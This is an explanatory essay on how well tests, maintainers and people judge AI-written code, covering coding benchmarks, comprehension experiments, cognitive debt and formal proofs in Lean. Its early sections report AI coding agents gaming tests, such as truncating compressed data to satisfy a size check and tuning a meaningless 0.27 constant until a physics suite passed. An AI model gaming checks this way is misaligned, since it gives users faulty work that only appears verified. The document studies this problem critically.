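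Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that measured this effect. Two models used automatically generated tests to revise their code, and the researchers then ran tests the models had not seen. Before the revisions, 229 changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the unseen ones. Afterwards, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the unseen ones. Revision therefore helped, but much less than the gain on the generated tests alone would imply: 22 more changes passed those tests, and only 8 more passed both sets. The result for GPT-4o was similar, with 22 more changes passing the generated tests and 9 more passing both sets.

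Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. This makes a model more likely to repeat whatever approach produced the pass, and it reinforces a shortcut that the tests don't catch just as much as a real solution. Telling a trained model to "make the tests pass" creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because the instruction mentions the tests but not the purpose.

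Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task that included making a compressed file smaller than another file. The test compared only their sizes. An agent wrote code that cut off the end of the compressed data if it was too long. A comment in the code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The result passed the test but was no longer a valid compressed file.

The 34.4% of passing attempts that violated a requirement in that study include ordinary oversights as well as deliberate gaming. An agent may, for example, overlook an unusual input that the tests don't cover. The user gets faulty work in both cases, but a clearer description may help an agent that overlooked a case, while an agent that exploits the tests may find another shortcut.

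People also write code that fits the tests too closely. Smith and colleagues found this in repairs by novice programmers, in a study summarized by Wu and colleagues.

Keeping some tests hidden from the agent helps, but somebody has to write them, and an agent's own tests are a poor substitute. In a case described by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had to make Django, a tool for building websites, accept only true or false for a certain search option. The model added a check and a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so the program still accepted 1, and a hidden test caught the error.

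Guo and colleagues also tried to replace the hidden tests with independent automatic checks. They generated new tests, kept only those that failed on the old code, and gave unresolved cases to an AI reviewer. On GPT-5.4's work, this system rejected 76% of the faulty changes but also 66% of the acceptable ones, so a rejection was weak evidence that a change was faulty.

### A physics calculation that passed for the wrong reason

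*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a case in which the tests passed but a person could still tell that the work was invalid. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code while it wrote about 2,100 lines of software that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, already does this calculation, so the tests compared the new program's results with CLASS-PT's.

This worked well for ordinary mistakes. Nguyen documented 15 problems over 57 working sessions, and the agent solved 10 of them without help, usually by finding the first intermediate number that differed from CLASS-PT's. It solved two more after Nguyen pointed out that some values were the wrong size.

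Another problem took up 33 sessions. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and the movement of matter blurs it. The agent had designed the program to treat the blur as the same in every direction. For some of the predictions, the blur depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight, so no adjustment within that design could make all the results right.

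The tests did fail, with errors between 8% and 86%, but they didn't show why. The agent kept adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one result and worsened another. The agent defended its design when Nguyen suggested in general terms that it might be wrong. After Nguyen told the agent that the blur depends on direction, it rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to about 2% or less.

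Two of the nine results were still slightly outside the limit. The agent added a multiplier to one term of the formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine results within 1% of CLASS-PT's. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change. Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory. It had no meaning there, and CLASS-PT contained no such number. The agent had chosen it to match the tests, which used only one set of assumptions about the universe, such as how much matter it contains. There was no reason to expect 0.27 to work for any other set.

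The correct repair was to apply the direction-dependent blur to one more part of the calculation. It took three lines of code, needed no adjustable number, and passed the same tests. Tests under other assumptions could have distinguished the two versions, and so could anyone who asked where the 0.27 came from. More comparisons under the same assumptions would not have helped, because the suite already checked hundreds of points. The project had banned "fudge factors" in writing from the start, but the agent apparently didn't recognize 0.27 as one.

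This was one project, supervised and reported by the same person, so it can't show how often such errors happen. Nobody repeated the project with a different model or different rules, so the case doesn't establish Nguyen's conclusion that the rules of supervision mattered more than the model's ability.

In a smaller case from nuclear physics, *FUSION* (2026) describes an AI assistant that wrote an input file for the established program FRESCO but used the wrong convention for radii, which made every radius 22% too large. FRESCO ran without a warning and produced a smooth, plausible curve. To make such errors easier to notice, the FUSION system has its agent modify an input file that is known to work, and requires a numerical check before the agent reports a result.

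### What maintainers would merge

Tests usually check what a program does. Maintainers also care whether a change fits the rest of the code and whether others can work with it later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured the difference by having four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and they decided whether they would merge each pull request or ask for changes.

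The pull requests came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. To check whether the tests reject good work, METR also included 31 that had failed, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found a far higher rate, but OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed.

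The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The adjusted figure is less precise than it looks, because the 68% is based on only 47 human changes and could easily be off by ten points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

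The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change that had passed:

- It did not solve the problem or contained a bug.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two mean that the tests passed work that didn't function. A change can meet every requirement in the problem description and still be something maintainers don't want to look after, so METR's result is not an estimate of b. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

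The conditions were harder for the AI in one important way, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the change. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The review also favored the AI in some ways, since METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI's changes and told the maintainers not to require new tests. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human changes.

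Estimates of how long a task AI can handle also depend on how its work is judged. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR's estimates of the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers these figures less stable than its main result because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

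The data cover only five models, so they show little about progress. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The blog Entropic Thoughts argues that a flat line fits the later acceptance rates better than a rising one, and that the models had not become better at programming for over a year, which is a lot to infer from so few models.

No published study appears to repeat METR's comparison with models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nearest is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described in Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects set the criteria for whether they would merge a change, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met them on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. This figure can't be compared with METR's, because it covers only the hardest tasks and isn't adjusted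 for how often human changes would meet the same criteria. That adjustment matters because METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human changes.

### Keeping code working over months

Most benchmarks test a change once, right after the agent makes it, but poor design may cause no failure until someone has to build on it. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba tried to measure this delayed effect. They took 100 pairs of older and newer versions from 68 Python projects. The versions in each pair were on average 233 days and 71 commits apart.

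The agents start with the older version and try to make it pass the newer version's tests. They work for up to 20 rounds, not for 233 days. In each round, one agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. A bad decision in an early round can cause trouble in a later one.

After each round, the benchmark counts how many of the tests pass. If the older version passes 100 tests and the newer one 150, an agent that reaches 125 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. An agent that falls to 90 has lost a tenth of the original passes and scores −0.1. The overall score is a weighted average over N rounds:

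score = (γ × a₁ + γ² × a₂ + … + γᴺ × aₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

Here a₁ is the score after the first round, aₙ is the score after the last, and γ sets how much the later rounds count. Suppose one agent scores 0.8 and then 0.4, while another scores 0.4 and then 0.8. With γ = 1, both get 0.6. With γ = 2, the first agent gets 0.53 and the second agent gets 0.67, because the second left the code in better condition.

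An agent can raise this score while breaking features that used to work, as long as it repairs more tests than it breaks. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks that an agent completed without ever breaking a previously passing test. Most of the 20 models did this on fewer than 25% of tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did it on more than half.

Even a small risk in each round can produce such low figures. If every task took 20 rounds and each round had a 7% chance of breaking something, an agent would get through only about 23% of tasks without breaking anything. With a 3% chance per round, it would get through 54%.

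Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, quoted a summary of the results on social media describing eight months of code maintenance as where AI "completely collapses", although he added that some of the latest systems had done better. The paper is more positive than that summary. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. The paper gives no comparable rate for human developers. The projects' own developers may have broken tests between the two versions, and breaking a test for a while can be a sensible step in a redesign.

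Chen and colleagues also compared the style of AI and human code on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on a tool that checks surface conventions such as line length and naming. All 20 did worse than people on an index of maintainability, which accounts for how complicated the code's logic is. The index is calculated from the code, so it doesn't measure how hard a person would find the code to understand or change.

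## How well people understand what AI wrote for them

A maintainability index rates code but doesn't measure whether anyone understands it. Researchers have to test people to find that out, and they have only recently begun to test people who got their code from an AI system.

### Ways to test understanding

Suppose a developer has merged the one-line leap-year function. A researcher could ask the developer to explain what the percent sign does, or to predict what the function returns for 2100. The researcher could also secretly change the 4 to a 5 and see whether the developer finds the fault, or ask the developer to rewrite the function to follow the full Gregorian rule.

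Each of these tests has a weakness. Someone has to grade explanations, and a fluent one may only repeat the task description. Predictions are easier to mark. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked students how a web application would behave without a certain block of code. But people can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Planted faults resemble the alterations in mutation testing, except that a person, not a test suite, has to catch them. They work for almost any program and are easy to score, but someone who remembers the original text can spot an altered line without understanding it. Changing the code is closest to a programmer's real work, but success also depends on how good the original code was.

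Researchers rarely used these tests on people's own code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked an earlier review of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on code they had written, although programming teachers have often asked students about their own programs. Researchers generally assumed that people understand what they write.

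### Naur's view of programming

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a well-known argument for that assumption in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, and that the program's text is secondary. By "theory" he meant working knowledge that nobody can fully write down. A programmer who has it can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each piece of the code is the way it is, and can see how best to fit in a new requirement.

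One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the complete annotated code, extensive documentation and advice from the original programmers. Even so, it proposed several changes that didn't use the compiler's existing features for such extensions and would have spoiled the design with patches. The original programmers saw this immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without their help, the original design was still visible, but so many additions had piled up that the design was no longer much use.

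Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from documentation alone and would often do better to write a new program.

Somebody once understood the old COBOL programs in banks, but an AI agent can produce a working program that no person has ever understood. In Naur's terms, such a program is dead from the start, and its owners are like the second group of compiler programmers with no first group to consult. They can ask an agent about the code, but in a new session the agent has only the code and any existing notes to work from, as they do. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who writes that the knowledge in an AI session "is simply gone" when the session ends.

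Naur's conclusion is probably too strong. Banks still change their COBOL programs decades after the authors retired, although slowly and at great expense. A person who directs an agent also knows what they asked for, and may have read and corrected the result. They may therefore have part of the theory, and experiments can help show how much.

### Cognitive debt and related terms

In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared some programming shortcuts to borrowing money. Programmers now call this technical debt. A team saves time by releasing code that isn't in good shape, then loses time later because the code is hard to change. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, popularized the term "cognitive debt" among programmers with a blog post in February 2026. Her later article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, added intent debt,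 the loss of the goals and reasons behind a system. The table applies these terms, and the related idea of skill loss, to the family-history website.

| Term | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | Well-organized code | The leap-year line appears in six different files |
| Cognitive debt | People's understanding of the system | Nobody on the team knows which pages use the line |
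| Intent debt | A record of goals and reasons | No note says whether treating 1900 as a leap year was deliberate |
| Loss of skill | A person's general ability | The developer can no longer write a date calculation without AI |

A team can have one of these problems without the others. Tidy AI-written code that nobody has read creates cognitive debt but little technical debt. A programmer can understand every step of Howard's payroll exception and still face intent debt, because nobody recorded why the exception exists. Teams also confuse these problems. Some programmers quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues say engineers blame messy code for slow work when the real problem is that they don't understand the system.

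Cognitive debt also depends on what people need to do. A developer who doesn't understand the date calculation has no debt if they only change the site's colors. A team can manage well if one member understands the calculation and the others know whom to ask.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding, and several others prefer "comprehension debt". Some writers use that term for one person's lack of understanding and "cognitive debt" for a whole team's. Others use "epistemic debt", or "verification debt" when people approve changes they haven't fully read. In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues had already used "cognitive debt" to mean the weaker mental engagement they observed in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. A study that reports "cognitive debt" may therefore have measured brain activity, a habit of relying on AI, or knowledge of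 a particular program.

### Finding faults in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues (November 2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced, with and without AI. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices.

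Each participant did one of three tasks alone, did another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would examine the code more closely than usual. Every program had to pass the researchers' tests before the participant could move on.

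The experimenter then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A fault might change a number by one or reverse a condition. Participants had to find the faults by reading, without help from AI or other tools.

| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
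| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 33 s | 42 s | 87 s |

The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and participants. The plain averages are 37, 60 and 109 seconds. One sentence in the paper mistakenly says that participants took 268% longer per fault in self-written code than in unseen code. The paper's tables show that they took 2.68 times as long in unseen code.

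By these measures, people understood AI-assisted code less well than their own but much better than unseen code written by a stranger. This is evidence that directing an AI teaches a person something about the result. The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code is less certain than the difference between either and unseen code. By the model's estimate, participants needed 22% less time per fault in self-written code than in AI-assisted code, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

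Much of the advantage of self-written code may have come from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Excluding those faults, they caught about 76% of the rest in their own code and 72% in the AI-assisted code. This comparison is rough, because people can't always tell how they noticed something and the remaining faults may not have been equally hard. But it suggests that participants' ability to reason about the two kinds of code differed much less than the overall share of faults they caught. After a month, the overall gap might be smaller because people forget, or larger if they remember the reasons behind a program longer than its exact wording. Oertel and colleagues tested participants in the same session, so we can't tell from their data which is true.

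AI still saved time overall. Participants took about 25 minutes to write a program alone and about 15 minutes with AI, or about 27 and 17 minutes including the time spent finding faults. Each search for faults took half a minute longer when they had written the program with AI, so they would have had to search the same program about 20 times to use up the time AI had saved.

With four faults in each program, participants missed an average of 0.46 in code they wrote themselves and 0.8 in AI-assisted code, a difference of about a third of a fault. Using AI would therefore lose more time than it saved if each missed fault caused more than about 28 minutes of extra work. Few programs this short would contain four faults, so the break-even time in ordinary work would probably be higher.

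Each program was a single method (a named piece of code, like a function), so participants could read all of it at once. In a large system, they would also have to know how the parts work together. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. It consistently failed the grading task on its first attempt when given only the task description, so participants who worked on that task with AI had to look for what was wrong. A stronger model might have given them less reason to read the code, but it might also have written code closer to what they expected.

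### Experiments with agents, existing code and new tools

The gap was larger when an agent wrote code directly into a person's files. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website with a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half, chosen at random, got an agent that edited their code. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

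Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, a difference researchers usually call large. They did worse on questions about which elements the code contained, which of two equivalent versions it used, and what a certain passage was for. They did not do clearly worse when asked to predict what would happen if someone changed a passage.

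Next, all the students had to extend their own website without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others, or slightly better. Balepur and colleagues think the agent's better code helped these students while their weaker understanding held them back. In support, they report that the agent group did worse on the extension when the analysis adjusted for how well each student had done on the first task.

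That adjustment is weaker evidence than the original random comparison. The agent improved the first website, so a chatbot user who did equally well was probably a stronger or more diligent student than the agent user they are compared with. The researchers adjusted for scores on a 12-question background quiz, but so short a quiz can't measure all such differences.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether AI helps people understand code that others wrote. Fifteen graduate students added two features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines, the first without GitHub Copilot and the second with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their overall comprehension scores showed no significant change. They already knew the application when they started using Copilot, which should have raised their second score, and a harmful effect of Copilot could have cancelled out the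 increase. They may also have been tired by then, or 15 people may have been too few to reveal a real change.

Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) also found no major difference between working with and without AI, but their study of 21 people was too small to rule out a moderate one. An average over all participants can also hide a group that struggles. According to Oertel and colleagues, participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and had trouble answering questions about the code and applying what they had done to new tasks.

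Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning, which is related to, but different from, understanding a particular program. They asked 52 regular Python users to do two short tasks with Trio, a library (ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the participants had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

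The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the total. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship program, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were clearly faster, but many of the people without AI lost time on ordinary Python errors. Shen and Tamkin added hints about these errors to the main study.

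The gap between people with AI and people without it was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they had more practice. A developer who depends on AI to learn a library may therefore be less able to notice when AI later misuses it.

The two experiments that tested people on code they had just made, by Oertel and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues, both found that people understood the code less well when they had used AI. The loss looks larger with an agent than with a chat, perhaps because people learn less when AI does more of the work. But the tasks, participants and tests also differed, and neither team compared a chat and an agent under the same conditions. No experiment described here followed professionals for months as they used a 2026 agent on a large program.

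### Why some people understand more than others

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had used AI and sorted most of them into six groups by how they used it.

| What people did with AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
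| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows did about as well on the quiz as people without AI. The two best scorers started out like the people who had AI write everything, but then asked about the code. This suggests that people can accept AI-written code and still understand it. However, two people are very weak evidence, and participants chose their own habits, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The people in the last row were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they turned to AI because they were stuck.

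Balepur and colleagues had the same difficulty. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for students who accepted changes without reviewing them. But the careful reviewers had also scored higher on the background quiz, 71% to 60%. Even they averaged lower on the comprehension questions than the students who had written code with the chatbot.

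The evidence is mixed on how people's prompts relate to their understanding of the code. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions scored 74%, and those who copied the requirements into the prompt scored 65%. Balepur and colleagues call the second score the lowest, but their table shows 64% for students who asked the agent to explain the code. Those students may have asked because they were already confused. Copying also barely distinguishes the students, because 25 of the 27 agent users did it at some point. In the Java experiment, people took longer to find faults if they kept more of the AI's code or copied more of the task description into their prompts, and longest if they did both.

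In Qiao and colleagues' study, students with higher comprehension were 4.7 times as likely as the others to write some code and then go back to look at existing code. They may have been checking how the new code fit in.

Across these experiments, the people who understood more had usually done some of the reasoning themselves. Typing alone doesn't seem to be enough, since people in the Trio experiment who retyped the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it, although they took longer. Making mistakes may help more. Five participants in the Java experiment said they knew where to look for planted faults because of errors they had made while writing.

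How well people understand AI-written work also depends on their existing skill. Novices using an agent built websites that met about as many requirements as those of more skilled students, but the novices understood their websites less well.

### Whether people know what they don't understand

People have some idea of how well they understand their code. Before participants searched for faults, Oertel and colleagues asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Of the 33 with available ratings, 12 rated their own code higher, 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher, and 18 rated both the same. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per fault.

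The ratings were still too optimistic to replace a test. The typical rating for AI-assisted code was 5, the highest possible, yet participants then missed a fifth of the faults in it. Someone can understand a program well and still miss an altered symbol, so this doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But a manager who relied on them would learn little about which programs needed to be checked again.

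In interviews after the experiment, all participants agreed they generally understand AI-written code less well than their own. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self". People can also misjudge why code is hard to follow. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but AI had written that program too.

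Students who used the agent in the website experiment also reported weaker understanding, and their ratings tended to match their test scores. Most still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Participants in the Trio experiment who used AI reported that they had learned less, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know.

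These results are more encouraging than METR's finding that developers wrongly believed AI had made them faster. But people can know that they understand a program less well without knowing which part they have misunderstood. Someone who thinks every fourth year is a leap year may rate their understanding of the leap-year function as perfect. None of these experiments tested whether the passages people were unsure about were the ones they had misunderstood.

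### What programmers notice and do about it

For a study published in October 2026, Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 articles, company posts, reports and preprints about the loss of understanding in AI-assisted programming. They did not survey or interview programmers. People who write about a problem may have unusually strong opinions about it, so the collection shows what programmers have noticed and tried, but not how common those problems and remedies are.

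Several writers noticed gaps in their understanding of the code only when they needed that knowledge. They couldn't explain a function that passed all its tests, or found six-month-old code strangely hard to debug. Some pasted error messages into a chat without first thinking about the cause. Others avoided parts of a system they no longer trusted, or felt a new kind of anxiety about their work. One wrote that a ten-minute repair can take four hours when nobody understands the system.

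Teams may also see indirect signs in their records, such as longer repairs after failures or more reverts, but repairs can take longer for many other reasons. One writer suggests checking more directly every three months by picking AI-written files that change often and seeing whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using such results to judge individuals, because people would then have a reason to hide what they don't understand.

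Some writers advise programmers to keep changes small enough for a person to understand. One programmer never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Others split a task into steps and check each one before starting the next. Seven participants in the Java experiment already limited how much code they asked for at once.

Another remedy is to require an explanation of each change before merging it. Under one proposed rule, at least one person must fully understand each AI-written change before it goes into use. Another writer describes setting up an agent that quizzes the developer about a change and blocks the change until the developer can explain it. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend that reviewers treat a poor explanation as a gap to close before merging, rather than a reason to reject the change.

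Some programmers also record their decisions: what problem a change solves, why they chose this solution, what unusual cases they know of and what they gave up. This mainly reduces intent debt. If Naur was right, written records can't preserve all of a program's theory, so some teams also have people explain code to each other, work in pairs or take turns looking after different parts of the system. Others have AI explain the code, although one writer warns that AI explanations are no substitute for a team deciding what it believes.

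Almost none of this advice has support from a controlled test of AI-assisted work. Tavantzis and colleagues list evaluating it as future work. The restricted chatbot comes closest to a tested remedy in these experiments, because Balepur and colleagues assigned it at random. It left students with a better understanding than the agent did, but their first websites were worse and took longer. The chatbot also lacked the agent's main benefit, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone can use an agent fully and still understand the result.

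Another proposed remedy, retyping AI-written code, looks doubtful. Some programmers recommend it to build understanding through muscle memory, but it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores in the Trio experiment. Participants chose for themselves whether to retype, so this was not a proper trial either.

Some indirect evidence supports requiring an explanation. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) in which people who relied on an outside aid did a task better but remembered less of it. This loss almost disappeared when people had to use the aid but knew that a memory test would follow. A developer who expects questions about a change might likewise pay more attention to it. But according to Anthropic's summary, participants in the Trio experiment also knew about their quiz in advance, and the AI group still did worse. Participants were told to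 work as fast as possible, and their scores didn't affect their pay. A rule that blocks a merge would give people a stronger reason to learn, but they might also learn to recite an explanation that AI wrote.

To test such a rule, a company could randomly require explanations for some AI-written changes and not for others. A month later, it could test how well the developers find planted faults in both sets of changes, or how well they extend them without AI. It would also have to measure the time spent on explanations, since a rule that improves understanding could still take more time than it saves.

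## Whether correct work also has to be understood

Requiring developers to explain AI-written changes takes time, and that time is wasted if nobody needs the understanding. Some programmers think nobody does. Their argument has three premises:

1. What matters about a piece of work is what it does.
2. Good enough checks can establish what it does.
3. If the work has to change, AI can change it.

Some people conclude that nobody needs to understand AI-generated work if it is correct. They can accept that people understand AI-written code less well than code they wrote themselves, and that many test suites are weak. But they would spend the time improving the checks rather than explaining the work.

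In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) expects that agents will soon write most useful software and that people will review only the end result. Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, bases this partly on the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. One developer had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The agents made 6,778 commits in 11 days, and the merge added 1,009,257 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all.

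Bun is a favorable case because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Dix also expects "a mountain of slop" and suspects that most of the recent surge in new code comes from side projects and internal tools that nobody considers critical.

OpenAI used agents for a more important product, the advertising system in ChatGPT. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Brian Yang described building it with no human-written code. But the team used several layers of tests, confined its agents to sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit damage) and reviewed pull requests in batches. Yang warned about poor code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

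### The comparison with compilers

People already rely on compilers, whose output they almost never read. Few programmers could explain the processor instructions a compiler produces from their C code, and nobody thinks they are careless for not trying. On this view, AI is the next step, in which an English request replaces the C code and only machines need to read the code an agent writes.

Programmers trust compilers even though compilers have bugs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs. Ordinary programs rarely trigger such bugs. Because millions of people use the same few compilers, somebody usually runs into a serious bug early, and one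 repair fixes it for everyone. If an AI agent makes a mistake in one company's payroll program, only that company is likely to find it.

A compiler also starts from a precise statement. The C standard defines what most code should do, so programmers can tell a compiler bug from a mistake in their own code. An English request such as "list everyone who bought something in the last month" could mean the last 30 days or the last calendar month. If the agent picks the wrong meaning, nobody can find the mistake by comparing the code with the request.

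Programmers also keep their C code and compile it again after each change. People who work with agents usually keep only the generated code. This is like compiling a program, deleting the source code and then having to edit the machine code.

AI can also do a compiler's job. *SuperCoder* (2025) trains models to take a C program and the instructions a standard compiler produced for it, and write faster instructions. The models' input is as precise as a compiler's, but their training reward depends on tests, which compare the old and new instructions only on the inputs somebody tried. Developers of LLVM, the basis of many compilers, have a stronger check for some of their optimizations, a tool that tries to prove that the old and new instructions agree on every input.

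The comparison therefore supports leaving the output unread if people have stated exactly what they want and a reliable check confirms that the output matches that statement. Few software projects meet both conditions, but some mathematics does.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof. An agent that revises code until it passes a test suite may produce a wrong program that passes, but Lean should reject every invalid proof an agent submits, however many it tries, unless the core program has a bug.

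This guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. The example below applies Lean to the one-line leap-year function.

```
def isLeap (y : Nat) : Bool := y % 4 == 0

theorem isLeap_correct (y : Nat) :
    isLeap y = true ↔ y % 4 = 0 := by
  simp [isLeap]
```

The theorem states that the function returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 4, and the last line has Lean prove this from the definition. Lean accepts the proof, which covers every year, including those the three original tests missed. But the function is still wrong for 1900, and the proof doesn't reveal this because the theorem states the four-year rule instead of the Gregorian one. If the author had stated the full Gregorian rule, no proof would have been possible.

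Formal statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. A theorem about every year that is divisible by 400 but not by 4 is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such years. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 1900 minus 1901 equals 0. An age formula that uses these numbers would give someone born in 1901 an age of 0 in 1900, and Lean would give no warning.

To catch such mistakes, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so this saves a lot of reading. The reader can also ask for proofs of simple consequences, such as that 1900 is not a leap year. However, only someone who understands the subject can tell whether the statement is right.

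Lean also lets an author leave a step unproved by writing "sorry" in its place. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such gaps. This is good evidence that the formal theorems are true, but it doesn't show that they match the original problems.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and selected 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough to publish, covering 372 groups of related results.

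About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). To judge whether one of these results is true, a reader can concentrate on the formal statement, but for the other 58% somebody has to follow the argument itself. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier test on ten research problems, acknowledges that the correctness of such work "is hard to establish without expert review".

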